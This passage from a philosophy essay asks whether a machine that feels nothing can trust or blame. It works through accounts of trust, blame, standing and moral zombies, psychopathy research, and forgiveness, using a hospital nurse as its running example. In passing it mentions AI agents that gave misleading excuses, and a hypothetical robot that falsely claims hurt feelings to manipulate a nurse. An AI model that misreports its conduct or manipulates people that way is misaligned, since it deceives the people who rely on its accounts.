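3. Nothing matters to a machine.
4. Therefore, a machine can neither trust nor blame, however good its judgments are.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Philosophers of trust and blame disagree mostly about the first premise, and the dispute about machine consciousness concerns the other two.

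### What it takes to trust

The first premise comes mainly from Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. On her account, people who trust also leave others some freedom to harm them, so someone who keeps adding checks eventually stops trusting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). The hospital's machine could meet part of this condition by handing over the keys without recording each time the cupboard opens. But it would also need something of its own to lose. A designer could give it a budget and deduct the cost of any stolen drugs, though it is debatable whether the machine would lose anything or a number in a file would just get smaller.

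*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", which is weaker than many philosophers remember. A colleague who forgets to cover a shift lets people down without betraying them. If being let down is enough for trust, a machine might need only a plan that depends on someone and a view about what that person ought to do.

Richard Holton puts more weight on feeling. He thinks we rely on something when we plan on its happening, even if we have doubts. A machine that counts on a particular nurse when it schedules the midnight drug round already does this. Trust adds what Holton calls the participant stance, which means treating someone as responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed. To trust the nurse, then, the machine would need to be able to feel betrayed. It would also need to know when that feeling is out of place because, as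 Karen Jones objects, people sometimes fail by accident. A nurse who loses the keys through a hole in her pocket, for example, hasn't betrayed anyone.

Margaret Urban Walker develops Holton's idea in terms of expectations. We expect people we trust to do what they should, which is different from predicting that they will. A machine can represent this difference, for example by predicting that a nurse will leave the cupboard unlocked while also representing that she ought to lock it. Walker's version therefore gives the argument much less support, unless expecting something of someone requires caring whether they do it.

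One of Holton's examples shows why a correct belief about someone's motives isn't enough for trust. A confidence trickster correctly relies on his victim's goodwill to get money, but he doesn't trust the victim. A program that worked out which nurses were too kind to refuse extra shifts, and kept asking them, would be in much the same position. Zac Cogley suggests that the trickster doesn't believe the victim owes him goodwill. A machine could in principle believe that people owe it goodwill, but it is unclear what goodwill anyone owes a scheduling program.

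Jones originally described trust as optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, along with the expectation that they will respond to the thought that we are counting on them. This optimism is an affective attitude, meaning it involves feeling, and it limits the conclusions we draw about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is late. Someone who distrusts her may decide that she doesn't care about their feelings, while a trusting friend would hardly consider that explanation.

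An inverse-planning program could imitate this by giving bad motives a low prior probability, or by leaving them off its list of hypotheses. Whether that would amount to optimism depends on whether an emotion is more than its effects on thought and behaviour. Imitating trust in this way would also make the machine worse at investigating wrongdoing, since on Jones's account trusting people can get in the way of judging them. If drugs went missing, the hospital would want the machine to consider whether anyone with a key had stolen them, including the nurses it had come to trust.

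On Katherine Hawley's account, we trust someone to do something if we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to do it, whatever their motive. Trust in this sense doesn't require any feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of someone who depends on a colleague to bring lunch. If the colleague has made no commitment, this is only reliance. But if the two eat together regularly and have talked about the next day's meal, the person can reasonably feel betrayed when the colleague brings no food. To trust someone in this way, a machine would need a record of that person's commitments, a belief that they will keep them, and a plan that depends on their doing so.

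Jason D'Cruz objects to Hawley's matching account of distrust, on which we distrust someone when we believe they have a commitment but don't rely on them to keep it. He describes a financier who buys insurance that pays out if borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do so, but he doesn't seem to distrust them. A trading program could make the same purchase. The example suggests that trust and distrust involve some further attitude toward the people concerned, though it doesn't show that this attitude must be a feeling.

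Cognitive accounts, which treat trust mainly as an expectation, seem the easiest for a machine to satisfy. On the simplest account, we trust people when we rely on them because we think the risk of doing so is low. In this sense, the hospital's machine clearly trusts the nurse, and a bank's credit software trusts borrowers. Critics object that such accounts fail to distinguish trust from reliance.

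Russell Hardin's account is more demanding. He holds that we trust people when we expect them to treat our interests as part of their own because they want to maintain their relationship with us. The usual objection is that a bad motive can meet this condition. For example, an employer might treat his female employees well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about.

Inverse planning could give a machine a model of the nurse's motives, but on Hardin's account the machine would also need interests of its own for her to consider. If only the hospital's interests are at stake, it seems more accurate to say that the hospital, helped by the machine, trusts her. So even this leading cognitive account requires the one who trusts to have something at stake, though not to feel anything about it.

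Writers on AI disagree in similar ways. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) treats trust as a mutual commitment that changes what both parties may and must do. It criticises roboticists for using a one-way definition, under which people can trust robots even though robots can't currently trust them back. If trust has to be mutual, a machine that can't take on obligations can't take part in it.

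Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, argues that AI systems have a form of agency that lets them enter relationships of trust or distrust with people. That may be enough for Hawley's account, but it doesn't answer Baier, because a system can pursue a goal without caring whether it succeeds. Ryan's definition of trust, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was meant for deciding whether people can trust AI, but it raises the same difficulty when the machine is the one trusting. A machine could easily have confidence in someone and believe them competent. It is less clear that it could be vulnerable to them or feel betrayed, which the definition also includes.

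### What it takes to blame

Most accounts that connect blame with emotion start from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson's reactive attitudes include resentment at a wrong to oneself, indignation at a wrong to someone else, and guilt about one's own conduct. If a stranger steps on your hand, it hurts as much whether he does it by accident or out of contempt, but you will probably resent it only if he meant it. Tognazzini (2013) describes the affective account of blame, on which blaming someone consists in feeling one of these emotions. The emotions also express a demand that people show one another some goodwill.

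A machine could tell the careless nurse that she had shown too little regard for her patient, and ask her to explain herself, without feeling anything toward her. On the affective account, it wouldn't be blaming her. Strawson contrasted the reactive attitudes with an objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. The objective attitude fits a machine designed to reduce drug errors fairly well. Such a machine might recommend retraining for the nurse and clearer labels for the bottles, and compare the two only by how many errors each would prevent.

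People can have something at stake without standing to lose anything. They are indignant about poisonings they read about in the newspaper because what happened to the victim matters to them. The most plausible version of the second premise therefore requires a being to care about itself or others. A machine with no interests of its own could meet that requirement by caring about patients.

According to T. M. Scanlon, we blame someone when we judge that their attitudes have damaged our relationship with them and we change our own attitudes and intentions in response. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) summarises this as a response to "the impairment of a relationship". Scanlon doesn't think blame has to involve an emotion. For example, someone who learns that a friend has joined in cruel jokes about them may stop confiding in that friend, with or without anger.

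Machines can already change how they deal with people, as when the security system lowers an employee's trust score after a confirmed alert. But the system does this to reduce the risk of another incident, and blame doesn't always have that purpose. People blame dead relatives, who can no longer harm anyone. To blame the nurse in Scanlon's sense, a machine would have to respond to her lack of regard for the patient even if she had since retired.

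The machine would also need a relationship with the nurse that her conduct could damage. Coates and Tognazzini, in *The Contours of Blame*, quote Strawson's list of the relationships in which people hold one another to account, which ranges from lovers and colleagues to "chance parties to an enormous range of transactions". A machine could be a party to a transaction, and an assistant that had worked with the nurse for years might be something like a colleague. Scanlon also thinks that rational beings have a basic moral relationship even if they have never met, but a machine would have that relationship only if it counted as a rational being.

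On purely cognitive accounts, blaming someone requires only a judgment about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Zimmerman, who holds that to blame someone is to judge that there is a "debit" in their moral ledger. A machine that can really make moral judgments can do this. The encyclopedia uses Scanlon's earlier work to answer the worry that such a judgment is too cold to be blame. On that view, these judgments are more than descriptions because most people care about their moral selves and what others think of them. Blame then gets its force from what matters to the person blamed, so if this is right, the person judging the nurse doesn't need to have anything at stake, although the nurse does.

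If we grant that nothing matters to a machine, these accounts give different answers on whether it can trust or blame:

| Account | What the machine would lack | Can it trust or blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Baier on trust | Anything of its own to lose | No |
| Holton on trust | Readiness to feel betrayed | No |
| Jones's early account of trust | Felt optimism | No |
| Hardin on trust | Interests for others to consider | Only on behalf of someone who has them |
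| Hawley on trust | Nothing essential | Yes |
| Strawson on blame | Resentment and indignation | No |
| Scanlon on blame | Probably a relationship that a wrong could damage | Doubtful |
| Zimmerman on blame | Nothing essential | Yes |

Some of this disagreement is about how to use the words. We could say that a machine trusts in Hawley's sense but not in Holton's, without anyone being mistaken about what the machine does. But the trickster and the financier show that a definition can fit ordinary cases of trust or distrust badly, so we can't choose one just because it gives the answer we want.

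### The right to blame

Someone may be able to blame a person without having the right to do so. Philosophers call that right "standing". *What Is an Excuse* (2018) describes blame as positional, because the appropriate response to a wrong depends partly on who is responding.

A machine could lack standing to blame someone. If the hospital's software had failed to pass on the notice about the swapped bottles, it would have little standing to reproach the nurse for missing it. The AI agents that made misleading excuses but doubted colleagues who gave similar ones would be hypocrites if they blamed those colleagues. The wrong might also be none of the machine's business. The patient and the nurse's colleagues have standing to blame her, but a machine would probably have to speak for the hospital, much as a judge speaks for the state.

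Stephen Darwall's account of moral demands creates a more basic difficulty. *AI and the Second Person Standpoint* explains that, for Darwall, holding someone to account requires mutual recognition, in which each party accepts the other's authority to make moral demands and competence to answer them. So a machine could hold the nurse to account only if the nurse could hold it to account in return. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports a recent argument, based on Strawson and the philosopher Hannah Arendt, that language models can't be accountable because they aren't moral agents. If that is correct, then on Darwall's view they can't hold anyone else to account in their own name.

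Lacking the standing to blame is different from being unable to blame, at least in ordinary cases. A hypocrite does blame people, and we object because he has similar faults himself. A machine could have real feelings and still lack standing. If a hospital authorised a machine to speak for it, the machine might acquire a limited kind of standing even without feelings.

### Moral zombies

The second and third premises depend on whether anything can matter to a being that doesn't feel. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that give to charity, protect vulnerable people, and insult and betray others just as people do, but without feeling pain, empathy or guilt. She argues that neither these zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because both lack sentience,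 the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

Véliz argues that we need to have felt pain to understand what hurting someone means. In her view, a being that feels nothing can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. Its "values" are at most items on a list, with numbers for their importance. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie may step back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain.

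She mainly argues against the idea that algorithms can be responsible for what they do. A machine could judge responsibility without bearing any, but if she is right about values, her argument also affects whether a machine can blame. It might correctly conclude that the nurse caused serious pain through carelessness, but it would represent the seriousness only as a number.

Some of Véliz's supporting points are out of date. For example, she wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it one way or another. People now change language models' answers by arguing with them, sometimes too easily. Véliz could say that the models are responding to words rather than reasons, but that claim would rest mainly on their lack of feeling.

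In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that a being without experiences could still have the abilities that moral agency requires. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing pain is usually wrong. Semler points out that we rely on this kind of knowledge when we think about other people's pain, since we don't feel it ourselves. We can also see that making an octopus suffer is wrong, even if we have no idea what its suffering is like.

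Véliz accepts that we can sympathise with kinds of pain we haven't felt, as someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is both necessary and enough. Semler asks why this small amount should make such a difference. Someone who has only known ordinary sadness may badly misjudge what depression is like, so our understanding of others' suffering can't come mostly from extrapolating from our own feelings. This is a good challenge, but it doesn't show that a being with no feelings could understand suffering. Semler acknowledges that the claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

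Semler also denies that caring about others requires feeling. If functionalists are right about desire, a machine could want patients to recover, and Semler suggests that a being without feelings might have more desires for others' benefit than for its own. If such desires are enough for something to matter to a machine, the third premise could be false of one that has never felt anything.

But Semler concedes that the argument won't convince people who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of moral responsibility. Semler's machine could understand why the nurse's carelessness was wrong, want her to take more care, and act on that desire, but it couldn't resent what she had done. So even if the machine were a moral agent, it would still be an open question whether it could blame her.

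Another possible reply to Véliz is that many philosophers regard corporations as moral agents, although corporations have no experiences of their own. It also sounds natural to say that a bank trusts a borrower. A defender of Véliz can answer that a bank is made up of people who have experiences, some of whom lose money if the borrower defaults. A machine has no members, so its stakes would have to be of some other kind or come from the people it acts for.

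### Judging with blunted feelings

People with psychopathy offer a partial test of whether moral judgment needs feeling, because they feel less than most people but still feel something. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulativeness and reduced guilt, remorse and empathy. Véliz argues that people who have it can report what others think is right and wrong but have no moral conviction of their own. If moral judgment does need feeling, their judgments should be abnormal.

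Early evidence suggested that people with psychopathy have trouble telling rules that depend on authority from those that don't. Children as young as three can do this. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, they think it is fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but they don't think a teacher can make it acceptable to hit someone. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this distinction in ten people with psychopathy and ten without, all from British secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes those with psychopathy as having been legally classified with "Psychopathic Disorder". They had trouble drawing the distinction. Unexpectedly, they tended to say that even minor breaches of convention were wrong whatever the authorities allowed. They also referred less often to the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

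One explanation is that the patients lacked empathy, so they didn't see a victim's suffering as a special reason against an act. Another is that patients who hope for release want to look reformed, and condemning everything is an easy way to do that.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) made that strategy useless in a study of 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners how many of the listed acts people considered wrong even without a rule against them, so condemning every act would produce mistakes. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, but two components of the score predicted worse performance. One of these components measures shallow emotion and lack of remorse.

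Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) instead used moral dilemmas to compare 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups made similar judgments, and each considered it less permissible to harm someone directly, for example by pushing them, than by an impersonal act such as throwing a switch. According to *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender*, Cima and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy seem to know right from wrong but fail to act on it. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but a later meta-analysis cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?* also found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments.

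People with psychopathy do judge some cases differently when the verdict depends on how much a victim suffers. In a 2012 study, Liane Young and others gave 20 prisoners with psychopathy and 25 without it stories that, like those about Grace, varied what a person intended and what happened. The groups differed only on accidents, which the prisoners with psychopathy considered more permissible. The researchers suggested that the victim's experience had less emotional effect on them. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas can miss such differences because they test abstract principles. In its study, members of the public judged causing distress and causing physical harm separately, and psychopathic traits did affect their judgments.

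People who give normal answers can also know a moral standard without holding it themselves. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in what they think society condemns and in what they condemn themselves. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* draws a related distinction between what people say is acceptable and what they say they would do.

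These studies suggest that a judge with blunted feelings can get most verdicts right, which counts against the claim that accuracy depends on normal moral emotion. They are weaker evidence about a judge with no feelings at all. People with psychopathy feel pain and pleasure, and they learned about right and wrong among people who condemned cruelty. A language model has learned from what people who condemn cruelty wrote, which may or may not be a good enough substitute. The result about accidents is also hard to interpret, because someone who thinks people are too harsh on honest mistakes might prefer the verdicts of the judge with psychopathy.

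Psychopathy also shows that having something at stake oneself is different from caring about others. A man with psychopathy may be furious when someone cheats him, and it would be strange to deny that he blames them. But he may lack indignation on a stranger's behalf. When he says correctly that a poisoner did wrong, he has judged the poisoner, but on Strawson's account he may not have blamed them. Most verdicts people want from machines concern wrongs to others, so giving a machine a budget to lose, or some other interest of its own, wouldn't be enough to make it blame in those cases.

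### When accuracy is enough

If a hospital board uses the machine's verdict as advice, it hardly matters whether the machine blames anyone. The board needs to know what the nurse believed, what she could have prevented and what her duties were. Its members can feel any indignation themselves, and they may reason better if they hear the facts first. But they also have to take responsibility for the decision. Véliz worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who build and use them will escape blame for the resulting harm. A manager who told the nurse that "the system" blamed her would be avoiding responsibility in this way.

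Accuracy is likewise enough for deciding who can safely hold the keys, but some trust is meant to change the person who receives it. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting trouble but hoping their trust will encourage responsible behaviour. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. A hospital might want to trust a nurse in the same way when she returns to work after stealing drugs. This could work less well if she thought she had been given the keys by a program that had nothing to lose and wasn't counting on her in any sense she cared about. Researchers could test this by giving staff the same responsibility and telling some that a manager had chosen them and others that software had.

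A rebuke can also be useful when the robot giving it feels nothing. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue that robots should be willing to rebuke people who propose to violate shared norms, even when this is impolite. They draw on Confucian ethics and stress that robots can persuade people to develop morally. On this view, a robot that sees a nurse about to skip reading the label could justifiably tell her that she is being careless with a patient's life. The rebuke would succeed if she then read the label. But if a robot without feelings also told her that she had hurt its feelings, it would be manipulating her.

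Forgiveness is harder to separate from the person who offers it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who forgives is prepared to blame but gives it up, so a machine that can't blame can't forgive. A machine may also lack the standing to forgive. Brandt (2024), in *Forgiveness and Negative Partiality*, holds that only a victim, or someone closely connected to the victim, can forgive. Black, in *What Third-Party Forgiveness Has to Offer*, argues that other people can have standing, partly because their forgiveness can help wrongdoers regain recognition of their worth. But even *In Defense of Third-Party Forgiveness* requires a suitable relation to the victim or the wrongdoer, along with empathetic engagement. A hospital's machine might have the relation, since it deals with both patient and nurse, but without feelings it could have empathy only in the sense of working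 out what each of them feels.

An apology likewise needs someone who can accept or refuse it. The machine could help the nurse write one and check that she had admitted what she did and hadn't made excuses. But if she addressed it to the machine, she would still owe the patient an apology.
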